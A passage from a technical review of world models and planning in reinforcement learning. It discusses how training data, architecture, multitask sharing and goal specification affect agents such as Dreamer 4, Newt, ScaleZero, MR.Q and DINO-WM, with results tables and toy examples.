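Every row used the same amount of experience and the same learning procedure, so the models in the lower rows most likely work more broadly because their training data was more varied. Training on five layouts helped when five obstacles moved, but not when there were ten. The gap between 72 and 67 percent is small enough to be due to chance.

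Before policy training, the model trained on data from the random environment predicted best across environments. The evenly spread layouts produced the most successful flying policy, so the best data for prediction may not be the best for flying.

*AdaJEPA* (2026) also found that variety mattered for a fixed number of trajectories, specifically variety in the shapes of the objects a planner had to push. Its model keeps correcting itself during use, which partly made up for missing coverage, but a gap remained when the new environment required visual features absent from training.

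### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Unlike a drone that learns by flying, Dreamer 4 had no influence on its training data when it learned Minecraft. It learned only from recordings, which comprised 2,541 hours of human play with the players' mouse and keyboard actions (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The world model first learned to predict the video. The agent then learned to imitate the players, and finally improved its policy on trajectories generated by the world model, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation.

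Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find a diamond without practising in the game, and it did so in 0.7 percent of 1,000 hour-long episodes. The best earlier offline agent, VPT, never made a wooden pickaxe despite training on 270,000 hours of web video with estimated actions, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

Hafner and colleagues also tested agents that only imitated the players. One started from random weights, one from the language and image model Gemma 3, and one from Dreamer 4's world model. These are the percentages of episodes in which each agent obtained an item:

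| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from the world model | Full Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Most of the improvement up to iron ore came from starting the agent with the world model's weights, before any training on imagined trajectories. Part of this improvement may be due to data, since the world model was trained on all the recordings and the agent that started from scratch was trained only on the relevant ones. Training on imagined trajectories helped most with the later items, and none of the agents that only imitated the players found a diamond. People also defined 20 subtasks with rewards and gave the agent the order in which to attempt them.

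The choice of recordings also mattered. The imitation policy learned from successful sequences, but Hafner and colleagues trained the world model's predictions on a general sample. Otherwise the training data would have contained too many successes, and the model's predictions of what follows an action would have been too optimistic.

Another experiment shows that a model doesn't need an example of every action in every place. The researchers trained the model on all the videos but supplied actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. They tested its predictions in the Nether and the End, two dimensions with different terrain and blocks. On two measures of image quality, it achieved 76 and 80 percent of the improvement that a model gained from having all the actions. A model trained without videos of the Nether predicted poorly there, so the model still needed videos of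 these places. Counting the recorded situations and actions would miss that what the model learned about actions in one place carried over to another.

### When the planner collects its own data

If an agent learns from its own experience, the planner partly determines what the training data contain. The argument from the learning procedure assumes that the data are an independent cause, which is not fully true here. In Hamrick and colleagues' Acrobot experiments, an agent that searched only to compute learning targets earned no reward, while one that also searched when collecting data made progress.

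This is a particular problem when rewards are rare, and it probably explains some of MuZero's zero scores in games such as Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose a task has ten stages, and at each stage a random action has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. An agent that starts again after every mistake completes all ten by luck about once in 10 trillion attempts. If it can return to the latest stage it reached and learn each right action after finding it once, it needs about 20 attempts per stage, or 200 in total.

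*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Mirror. A video model generates images of what an expert would do next, and a second network predicts which action would produce them. The prediction is often wrong at first, but the agent records what its action did and trains the second network on the result. When the agent gets stuck, the video model keeps generating the same next step until random variation produces the right action.

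Mirror made an iron pickaxe in Minecraft without rewards or examples of expert actions. Its video model had learned from 2,946 hours of recorded human play, which guided its exploration, but the agent collected the data about actions itself. DreamerV3 had no recordings, and found diamonds with the help of faster block breaking and rewards for intermediate items. In each case, what people supplied affected what experience the agent could get.

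### The same data can produce different models

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by gaps in the training data from errors that occur despite adequate coverage. Even where there are gaps, the data alone don't determine what a model will predict.

Suppose every recording of the delivery robot shows it going east from the corridor to the office. A model that predicts "office" for every action in the corridor fits these recordings perfectly, and so does a model that predicts "office" for east and, correctly, "mailroom" for west. Which one the learning procedure produces depends on the network and its training objective.

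Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, found this problem in practice. They trained several world models on recordings of PushT, a block-pushing task, and gave them all the same planner. Two of the models, LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model, each succeeded in 84.7 percent of cases. The researchers then tested them on a task that required moving around without touching the block. The recordings included the individual positions and movements, but rarely combined them as this task did. Sensorimotor World Model succeeded in 85.3 percent of cases and LeWorldModel in 27.3 percent.

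The two models have the same type of encoder and predictor, but Sensorimotor World Model is also trained to predict which action connects two successive states. This encourages it to encode what actions change. It uses a shorter history too, so the training objective may not account for the whole gap. The models' equal scores on the original task did not reveal the difference in reach.

Nam and colleagues also trained models on the objects' true positions instead of images. These models scored at least 99 percent on the avoidance task, but 54 to 71 percent on another variant that required new kinds of contact with the block, down from about 90 percent on the original. Free movement works much the same way everywhere, whereas the effect of a push depends on exactly where and how the robot touches the block.

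Dreamer 4's design tests give further evidence that architecture and training objectives matter. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the world model, each for 48 hours on the same recordings. Changing what the network predicts and how training weighs its errors reduced the distance between generated and real video from 124 to 57. They had also found earlier that larger versions of DreamerV3 performed better and needed less data.

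In the drone study, the best size for one part of the model's internal code gave a loss 35 to 50 percent lower than the worst size. Zanatta and colleagues conclude that such design choices affect a model's quality far more than its training environment does. Nearly the same choices worked best in all four environments, which supports the claim that the learning procedure is general. But a procedure with no built-in knowledge of a domain can still learn much less than another from the same data.

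### Data can limit a planner that has a perfect model

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from fixed recordings by simulating short trajectories with a learned model of the dynamics. When the researchers replaced the learned dynamics with the true dynamics and changed nothing else, the agents failed completely in most environments.

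The cause was the value function. Suppose all the recordings begin in the mailroom, and the agent imagines two steps from there. It can reach the office or an empty cupboard only on the second step. No imagined trajectory starts in either room, so training never corrects their values. If the network happens to value the cupboard at 30 and the office at 0, and moving carries a penalty of 1, the cupboard seems worth 29 and the delivery only 10. The agent goes to the cupboard although its model predicts every move correctly.

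In the real experiments, the predicted rewards stayed below 10. They would have had to be around 100 million for their errors to explain the inflated values. The agents had worked with learned models because a penalty for uncertain predictions also happened to keep them away from states with untrained values. With the true dynamics there was no uncertainty, so the penalty disappeared. Sims and colleagues instead made the value estimates more conservative, which worked with both learned and true dynamics.

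Training data can limit an agent through its value function even when its world model has no errors, and a planner can fail for reasons that have little to do with data. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that planning success dropped sharply after mild changes to the environment, but that the size of a model's prediction error poorly predicted which plans failed. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), planners failed when the target lay beyond the end of the imagined trajectory, even after the researchers replaced the learned model with the real simulator.

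## Can one trained network cover many domains, and does it need to plan?

MuZero, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 train new networks from scratch for each task. Their results show that one training procedure can produce a Go player and a Ms. Pac-Man player, but not that one agent can play both games. If a planner works in domain A with a model of A, and in domain B with a model of B, we might expect it to work in both with a single model that covers A and B.

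Models written as tables or files can be combined to cover several domains. For example, we can put the delivery robot's table and the shop's table in one file, and the small planner will choose the same actions as before. A neural network may have to use the same weights for both domains, so training on one can undo what it learned from the other.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and predicts that a push of strength a moves a cart by w × a. The correct w is 1 for a light cart and 0.5 for a heavy one. If the network trains equally on both, it minimises (w − 1)² + (w − 0.5)² and settles at 0.75, which is wrong for both carts. If it also receives a label for each cart, and has a second weight that depends on the label, it can learn both values. So whether one network can cover several tasks depends on what it shares between them and whether it can tell them apart.

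### One agent for 200 control tasks

Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, trained one agent, Newt, on 200 simulated tasks from ten collections, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games. Newt extends TD-MPC2 and keeps its planner almost unchanged.

To fit every task into one network, the researchers pad each observation to 128 numbers and each action to 16, and mask the unused ones. Newt also receives a written instruction that describes the robot's body and the task, such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location." A pretrained text encoder turns the instruction into 512 numbers, which go to every part of the network. In some collections the observations look the same whichever object the robot is supposed to move, so only the instruction identifies the goal. Without instructions, Newt's average score fell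 from 0.438 to 0.371 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Newt is first pretrained on 4,020 demonstrations, 10 to 40 for each task. Immediately afterward, the planner did worse than the policy alone because the value function was still inaccurate. The researchers therefore start the planner's search close to the policy's suggestions and gradually remove this bias.

After 100 million steps in total, or about 500,000 per task, Newt scored higher than the model-free methods PPO and FastTD3. But 200 separate TD-MPC2 agents did much better with the same total number of steps:

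| Collection | Tasks | Newt, 100 million steps | Separate agents, 100 million steps | Separate agents, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill3 (mostly robot arms) | 36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 49 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| DMControl (simple bodies) | 21 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Box2D (two-dimensional physics) | 8 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 6 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
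| Atari | 27 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| All ten collections | 200 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Newt's reach fell far short of the combined reach of the separate networks, even though it had the advantage of demonstrations from separate agents that had already trained for at least 5 million steps per task. Part of the gap may come from limited capacity, because one network of 20 million parameters replaces 200 networks. Hansen and colleagues found that larger networks and training batches helped, up to a point.

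Sharing one network looked better when data was scarce. After 20 million steps, Newt outscored the separate agents in ManiSkill3 (0.52 to 0.36) and DMControl (0.49 to 0.32), though the demonstrations probably account for some of that lead. Hansen and colleagues suspect Newt does poorly in MuJoCo, Box2D and Atari because their tasks have little in common. Many Atari games share only their controls, and Newt receives the contents of the console's memory instead of images, which makes it harder to reuse knowledge from other games.

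Newt uses the same weights for all 200 tasks, so its uneven scores must reflect how well one network learned each task and how hard each task is, rather than a switch from one model to another. As with MuZero, we can't tell which part of the network caused the low scores.

Performance dropped in most collections when the policy prior, rather than the planner, chose the actions, although the policy prior sometimes did better in MuJoCo.

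### What Newt can do with an unfamiliar task

The researchers also tested Newt on 20 tasks outside its training set. Without further training it scored 0.192, while an untrained agent scored 0.013. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, without demonstrations, the pretrained agent scored 0.868 and an agent that started from scratch scored 0.480. So training on many tasks extended Newt's reach slightly before any further training and gave it a large head start in learning new tasks. On Newt's Hugging Face page, its developers write that they don't expect it to work reliably on new tasks without further training.

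Some of Newt's failures had little to do with physics. In six tasks that required pushing an unfamiliar object, it succeeded 0.3 percent of the time when the instruction named the object correctly. When the instruction called the object a "cube", a word from training, success rose to 21 percent. In tasks that required picking an object up, the same change lowered success from 10.5 percent to zero. The scene was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how the network used the words. The dynamics, reward, value and policy networks all receive the instruction, so any of them could be involved.

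Hansen and colleagues tested how far ahead Newt's model could predict by making Newt carry out long plans without looking at the results. They had trained the model on sequences of only three steps. In two robot-arm tasks, plans kept 83 percent of normal performance after 24 steps. In a walking task they kept 25 percent after 48 steps, and in the Atari game Assault only 8 percent. The averages were 60 percent for the four tasks with 24-step plans and 24 percent for the four with 48-step plans, although the paper describes the results as close to normal control in most tasks. The planner normally avoids most of this error by planning again at every step.

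### How relatives of MuZero deal with interference

In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a single UniZero agent, which combines MuZero's tree search with a transformer world model, on eight Atari games at once. It quickly learned simple games such as Pong, but in more complex ones such as Seaquest, its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. At the same time, many of the network's neurons became almost inactive, which left it less able to learn anything new.

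One cause is gradient conflict. A gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights, and training adds up the gradients from all tasks. In the cart example, both carts' gradients raise w when w = 0. At w = 0.75, the light cart's gradient raises w and the heavy cart's lowers it by the same amount, so learning stops. In a large network, two tasks conflict when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative.

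Pu and colleagues tried several remedies. Labels for the tasks sped up early learning but didn't prevent the collapse, and a method for correcting the gradients made each training step about 40 percent slower with inconsistent benefits. The most effective change was a mixture of experts, which replaces some layers of the network with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only a few of them:

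output = Σ Gᵢ(x) × Expertᵢ(x)

Here Gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives to expert i, and it is zero for most experts. Two tasks that use different experts can't interfere in that layer.

The router has to learn this division first. Suppose that early in training, each of K tasks picks one of M experts at random. Pu and colleagues show that the expected conflict is then at most about

G × [1 − M! / ((M − K)! × Mᴷ)]

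where G is the largest conflict on any single expert, and the bracket is the probability that at least two tasks pick the same expert. With eight experts and two tasks, it is 0.125. With eight experts and eight tasks, it is 0.998, so random routing promises almost no protection. After the router has settled, the bound for two tasks becomes G × U / (ab), where a and b are the numbers of experts they use and U is the number they share. If each uses two experts and they share one, the bound is a quarter of G.

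The resulting agent, ScaleZero, trained on 26 Atari games with little data per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the results were:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 26 separate UniZero agents | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One UniZero agent | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One ScaleZero agent | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The mixture of experts restored the mean score across games but not the median, so it helped a lot in some games and little in a typical one. On 18 control tasks, one ScaleZero agent averaged 770 points, compared with 787 for separate agents. The ScaleZero agent had a separate encoder for each of these tasks, so only part of its network was shared.

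Zhang, Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach in *Mixture-of-World Models*, using separate modules to compress images from different tasks. Their single agent scored 110.4 percent of the human level on 26 Atari games, compared with 114.2 percent for 26 separate models. Both approaches come much closer to additive reach than Newt does, and both leave some weights unshared.

In one version of ScaleZero, training on a task stops once the agent has solved it, and the researchers freeze the existing weights and add small trainable modules for the remaining tasks. On the control tasks, this version matched the performance of the separate agents with 28.5 percent less experience than ordinary ScaleZero needed.

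### When the tasks share a body

The argument for a shared world model is strongest when the physics is the same in every task. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes EZ-M, an agent trained to control a simulated humanoid robot. If one task requires a left turn and another a right turn from the same position, their policies conflict. But a left turn has the same physical result in both tasks, so the dynamics model can learn from both without contradiction.

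They use this to estimate how much experience an agent needs. If learning the dynamics takes d steps and learning one task's rewards takes r, an agent with a shared model needs d + Kr steps for K tasks. A model-free agent that shares nothing between tasks needs K(d + r). If d is 900,000 and r is 100,000, nine tasks take 1.8 million steps with a shared model and 9 million without one.

This calculation assumes the worst case for model-free learning, in which the agent has to relearn the physics for every task. It also assumes that the dynamics are the same across tasks. In EZ-M's tests, task labels improved performance, especially when the dynamics and reward networks received them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels help to capture task-specific physics, which is plausible because some tasks add stairs, poles or hurdles to the surroundings of the same body.

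EZ-M uses a tree search that samples a set of candidate actions and repeatedly discards the worse half. EZ-M keeps a separate store of experience for each task and samples from all of them, which limits interference by preventing easy tasks from crowding out hard ones. Removing these separate stores hurt performance more than any other change. An extra training term makes each predicted value agree with the predicted reward plus the value of the next state.

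The average score on eight tasks rose as the number of tasks trained together increased from one to four to nine, with the total number of steps held fixed. EZ-M has 16 million parameters, yet it learned faster overall than BRC, a model-free agent with about a billion. BRC did better on a difficult sitting task, possibly because EZ-M's model had trouble predicting contact between parts of the robot's body.

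For this robot, adding tasks extended the agent's reach. Newt, by contrast, had to learn many different bodies and games, and Liu and colleagues expect their method to transfer less well between tasks with different bodies or dynamics.

### One language model for several board games

Although board games have no physics in common, they can be written in the same text format. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called MAV on written positions from chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled back row), Connect Four and Hex, in which players try to connect two sides of a board. Existing game engines supplied the value of each move.

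The prompt gives the game, a position and a move. In one response, MAV writes the new position, the legal moves and their estimated values. It therefore serves as the world model, the value function and the source of the policy prior for a Monte Carlo tree search. If a response breaks the required format, the search gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it.

The next table gives Elo ratings with and without search. A basic tree search that evaluates positions by random play has a rating of 0 in each game, so ratings are comparable only within a column.

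| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | not tested |

Search helped in every game. The gains in Connect Four and Hex are somewhat exaggerated, because the versions without search used a cruder way of reading MAV's values, which lowered performance in chess by about 50 points.

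In chess and Connect Four, the search used only MAV's own predictions of the rules. Even on random chess boards that never occur in normal play, MAV predicted the next position correctly 99.6 percent of the time. It had not learned to track positions well enough in Hex, so there the search used a real game engine. MAV's values still made the Hex search much stronger, so the network could guide search even in a game where it was not a usable world model.

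Learning four games did not noticeably weaken MAV's chess. Without search, it played chess about as well as the chess-only transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained, and it played Chess960 better. But MAV has 2.7 billion parameters, about ten times as many as that transformer, and its training data included Chess960.

Schultz and colleagues also trained a version on written-out search trees so that it could run a small search within a single response. It played chess better as they asked for larger trees. Like the Sokoban agent, this version had its search procedure in its trained weights.

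### Reuse without a planner

Model-free methods can cover many domains too. Hansen and colleagues trained one PPO agent on all 200 of their tasks, using one set of hyperparameters. PPO's default settings worked poorly, and adjusting them roughly doubled its score, but it still finished well behind Newt. Newt's lead doesn't show that covering many domains well requires a planner, because PPO is only one model-free method.

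MR.Q, the agent to which Chang and colleagues added a planner, is a stronger comparison. It normally acts without search, but its encoder learns partly from prediction. Extra networks predict the next encoded state, the reward and whether the episode will end. The training loss is

L = L_value + λ × L_prediction

where λ sets the weight of the prediction errors. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward only when it enters the office. Rewards tell it almost nothing during most of its journey, but every move shows whether it predicted the next room correctly. Learning to predict therefore gives the encoder much more to learn from. If someone deleted the prediction networks after training, MR.Q would act exactly as before.

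Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared MR.Q with Newt on Newt's own benchmark. In the main tests, which lasted 10 million steps, MR.Q trained faster than Newt and matched or beat it in all ten collections. It stayed ahead in longer runs of up to 50 million steps, though Hansen and colleagues designed Newt for 100 million. MR.Q also won in the five collections where the agents also received images.

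The gap was smaller when one agent had to learn all 200 tasks. After 2 million steps, MR.Q scored 0.11 and Newt 0.08. MR.Q then kept a lead of 5 to 8 percent for much of the training, but the two finished with about the same score.

The researchers then trained both agents further on 28 tasks that neither had seen:

| Steps of practice on each new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
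| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. Its advantage in transfer was therefore real on average but far from universal.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that learning good representations matters more than planning. They support this with PPO agents of four sizes, each trained on a single task. Making the agents larger helped little on its own, but adding predictive representations improved them at every size.

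Another of their tests fits this conclusion less well. They removed MR.Q's encoder and prediction networks, which leaves an older model-free method called TD3. They tested four collections, and MR.Q beat TD3 in three of them, but TD3 matched or beat Newt in all four. So in those collections, an agent could keep up with Newt without planning or learning to predict its environment. The test removed the encoder and the prediction networks together, so the difference between MR.Q and TD3 may not come from prediction alone.

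These results weaken the argument that, because the search stays fixed across domains, any change in competence comes from the world model. The learning rules of PPO and TD3 can also stay fixed across domains, and those methods have no world model to explain the change. Many general learning methods can be reused across domains, so reuse is not specific to planners with a replaceable model.

MR.Q is more compatible with the claim about world models, because it learns to predict the results of actions. But learning to predict only improves the features that its policy and value function use, and MR.Q doesn't use the predictions when it acts. If this predictive learning explains MR.Q's reach, that still wouldn't show that its reach depends on planning with a model.

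### The reply on behalf of planning

A defender of planning can object that 10 million steps is too short a test for Newt. That is only 50,000 steps for each of the 200 tasks, and Newt's planner depends on a value function that takes time to learn. Hansen and colleagues also phase out the planner's bias towards the policy between 2 million and 12 million steps. If Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept this schedule, the bias never fully ended in their shorter runs. If they scaled it to the length of training, the bias ended after 1.2 million steps. They also don't report whether Newt had its usual pretraining on demonstrations, which would matter most early in training.

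MR.Q was still ahead in the runs of 50 million steps, which partly answers this objection. But the outcome at 100 million steps remains uncertain, especially on all 200 tasks, where Newt had caught up by the end of training.

MR.Q and Newt also train their policies and value functions differently, so a better value function could explain some of MR.Q's lead. A closer comparison is between Newt with its planner and Newt acting from its policy alone, and planning helped in most collections. Chang and colleagues also found that, once they had corrected its value function, MR.Q with search did better than ordinary MR.Q on most groups of tasks.

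Planning may also help more in other domains. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested mostly continuous control tasks, and say it is unclear whether their results extend to tasks with long horizons. In board games, search added hundreds of Elo points to a network that already played well. A direct test for control tasks would be to train MR.Q on all 200 tasks for 100 million steps, with and without Chang and colleagues' corrected planner.

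## Can the same planner be given a new goal without retraining?

Of the 200 tasks Newt learned, 49 use the same simulated robot arm and differ mainly in what the arm has to do. Giving the arm a new job is a smaller change than moving from Go to Atari, because the physics stays the same. A planner's reach therefore depends on both the environments it can work in and the goals it can achieve in each. A world model that covers an environment but contains no goal might serve many goals.

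As johnswentworth argues, one search procedure can serve many goals. A route planner, for example, accepts any start and destination. It can also call itself to solve parts of a problem. To plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, it may need to find a route to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same kind.

The claim that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal assumes that different goals share constraints. It helps someone with a full calendar to look for a free hour first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the movies. Time, money and physics limit all of this person's plans, and usually the same few limits matter most, so a heuristic based on them works for many goals.

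The small water tank fits this account. If the target falls from 20 to 15 degrees above room temperature, the power needed to hold it falls from 1 to 0.75 kW, and the best first input when starting from 10 degrees falls from 4.70 to 2.60 kW. But the terminal weight P stays the same, because its formula contains only the tank's coefficients a and b.

The argument works less well for learned value functions. A value function trained on one reward has no input for the goal, unlike a straight-line distance, which takes the destination as an input. Suppose the delivery robot has stored a value of 10 for the corridor, and someone cancels the delivery and wants the robot to wait in the mailroom. A planner that looks one step ahead still scores going east at −1 + 10 = 9 and staying at 0, so the robot leaves.

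### Where each system stores its goal

| System | Where the goal is | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL planner | Problem file | A new goal description, from which the planner recomputes its heuristic |
| Model-predictive controller | Cost function | A new target or new weights |
| MuZero | Reward predictions, value function, policy and hidden state | Retraining the whole network |
| DreamerV3 | Reward predictor, critic and actor | Retraining these parts, and possibly little else |

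DreamerV3's world model learns mainly from reconstructing observations, so much of it could be reused while the policy learns the new goal. MuZero searches before it acts, but the search compares plans using predictions of the old reward. MuZero's hidden state may also lack information that the new goal needs.

### A fact that the old goal didn't need

Suppose two doors lead from the mailroom to the corridor. The automatic door switches on the corridor lamp, and the manual door leaves it off. Using either door gives a reward of -1 and delivering the parcel gives a reward of 10, so both routes have a value of 9. A value-equivalent model only has to predict rewards and values, so it can represent the lit corridor and the dark corridor by the same hidden state.

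Now the building's owner wants to save electricity and deducts 3 from the reward if the lamp is on when the parcel arrives:

| Route | Old goal | New goal, true value | New goal, predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic door | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Manual door | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |

Training a new reward predictor on the old hidden state doesn't solve the problem. Both routes give the predictor the same input, so if it sees equally many examples of each, it learns the average delivery reward of 8.5. Each route then scores −1 + 8.5 = 7.5, and more search won't help the planner choose between them. The model itself needs retraining to keep track of the lamp. If it had represented the lamp from the start, a new reward would have been enough.

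A value-equivalent model can discard the lamp but doesn't have to. Training without rewards doesn't guarantee that a model keeps everything, either. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that distinguish many images but omit physical variables needed for planning. Adding those variables as training targets improved both prediction and planning.

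### Planning towards an image

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, trained a world model on recorded images and actions without any rewards. An existing image network, DINOv2, turns each image into a grid of features. A second network learns to predict the next features from recent features and actions. To set a goal, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The cross-entropy method then looks for actions that minimise

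‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T are the predicted features at the end of the plan and z_g are the features of the goal image. A new image gives the planner a new goal without changing any weights.

The researchers also trained three earlier world models on the same recordings without rewards, and planned with them instead of using learned policies. The table gives the share of 50 random start and goal pairs for which each system succeeded:

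| World model | Maze | Wall with a door | Robot arm reaching | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| IRIS | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DreamerV3's world model can serve new goals in simple environments if a planner replaces the policy. Zhou and colleagues think TD-MPC2 scored zero because it learned poor representations without a reward signal. The same design did well on 104 tasks when it had rewards, so its success there depended on training for each goal.

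DINO-WM also came first on two tasks with rope and loose particles. It had more trouble with new objects than with new goals. When the researchers trained it on four block shapes and tested it on others, it succeeded only 34 percent of the time, though that was still the best result. They also note that the recordings must cover enough situations and actions, and must include a record of the actions taken, which most internet video lacks.

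*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the method to real robots. Its planning model, V-JEPA 2-AC, adds a predictor to a video encoder that had already learned from a large collection of videos. The predictor learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which included failures and had no task labels. The researchers then used it on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a policy network trained to imitate recorded behaviour and reach goal images:

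| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each lab ran only ten trials per task, so small differences mean little. People also tried several camera positions before settling on one that worked. For the last two tasks, in addition to the final image, they supplied one of the robot grasping the object and another of the object near its destination. The planner planned toward the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final image for 4.

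The planner needed these extra images. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a planner with the same kind of model never completed the pick-and-place tasks from the final image alone. To fetch a cup, the gripper usually has to move away from its position in the final image. A planner that plans only a short way ahead avoids this detour because it increases the distance to the goal.

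To fix this, the paper adds a second world model that predicts the results of longer stretches of movement. One planner uses this model to find a route to the final image, and the first predicted state on the route becomes the goal for the ordinary planner. Success rose from 0 to 70 percent with a cup and to 60 percent with a box. The ordinary planner's model kept the same design and training data, so the improvement came from adding the second model and its planner. In *H-JEPA*, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) also train models at several timescales. In a simulated maze, using three levels raised success from 18 to 73 percent.

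### Can a policy accept new goals too?

Like a planner, a goal-conditioned policy can take a goal as an input. It receives the current state and a desired state, and outputs an action directly. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four such policies, and a related model-free method called HILP, with a planner called PLDM. HILP learns a space in which distance reflects the number of steps between states, and a policy for moving in any direction in that space.

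The first environment was two rooms joined by a door. With 3 million steps of good data, the model-free methods reached new goals in 86 to 100 percent of trials and PLDM in 80 percent. When no recording passed through the door, PLDM fell to 34 percent and the four goal-conditioned policies to between 8 and 26 percent, while HILP stayed at 100 percent. So a learned policy can reach many goals in a familiar environment without planning, sometimes more reliably than a planner.

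PLDM did better when the goal changed from reaching a state to avoiding a pursuer. Reversing the sign of its cost made it maximise the distance to the pursuer instead of minimising it, with no extra training. The goal-conditioned policies couldn't attempt this because they accept only states to reach. HILP could also attempt it without extra training, by reversing its direction of movement, but PLDM escaped more effectively.

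PLDM also did best in unfamiliar mazes, even after training on only five layouts. In the later tests in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, however, PLDM reached the most distant goals in new mazes in 44 percent of trials, slightly behind the model-free method HIQL at 48 percent. Adding the second, slower model raised PLDM to 83 percent. HILP succeeded in only 10 percent of trials after a perfect score in the two rooms, so a method can reach a wide range of goals and still work in only a narrow range of environments.

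Sobal and colleagues tested only simple navigation, and planning made PLDM about 100 times slower than the model-free methods. On a block-pushing task, ordinary DINO-WM beat the model-free methods when goals were 25 and 50 steps away. At 75 steps, it succeeded in 17 percent of trials, slightly below the best model-free method's 20 percent, while the two-level version of DINO-WM succeeded in 61 percent.

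### From images to instructions

Photographing the finished task is often impractical, because someone would first have to do the task. *PILOT* (2026) instead uses a video model to generate images of intermediate stages from a written instruction. It averaged 68.8 percent success on four robot tasks.

In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) replace goal images with text instructions. Their model predicts the features of a future video, and an existing network that matches videos to text scores how well the predicted video fits the instruction. The world model learns without text.

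The planner was tested on 288 simulated tasks in which a robot had to choose a cube and place it on the right picture. The instructions and pictures were new, but all twelve required motions had appeared in training. The planner succeeded in 87 percent of tasks, while ten policy networks trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22 percent. The networks' movements were fine, but they often chose the wrong cube or destination. Because the planner only had to choose among recorded motions, the result is strong evidence that it can handle new instructions but little evidence that it can find new movements.

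Li and colleagues then replaced the model's predictions with the true outcomes. Success rose only from 87 to 93 percent. With a smaller network for matching video to text, success was just 33 percent even with perfect predictions. A planner with perfect predictions may still fail because it can't identify which result matches the goal.

### When the distance to the goal misleads

The same problem arises with images. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train a small encoder and predictor together without rewards, then plan by minimizing the squared distance between the predicted and desired states. The training doesn't require that distance to match the effort of getting from one state to the other.

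Hu (2026) tested this in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, using small environments where some actions cannot be undone. In one, an agent can push a cup along a table or tip it over. For the most distant goals, LeWorldModel's planner failed in 54 percent of trials with the cup and 42 percent in an environment with a cliff, even when Hu gave it exact predictions.

Hu's alternative is a distance that can differ between the two directions:

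d(x → y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

Suppose the encoder places the upright cup at (0, 3), a cup that has slid a little at (0.5, 2.5), and a tipped cup at (0.5, 0). The planner uses a distance that depends on direction. The distance from the upright cup to either of the others is 0.5, but the distance back is 0.5 from the slid cup and 3 from the tipped one. The planner adds the distances in both directions, so tipping the cup counts as a much larger change (3.5) than sliding it (1). The encoder learns these positions from the order of states in the recordings, where a tipped cup never stood up again.

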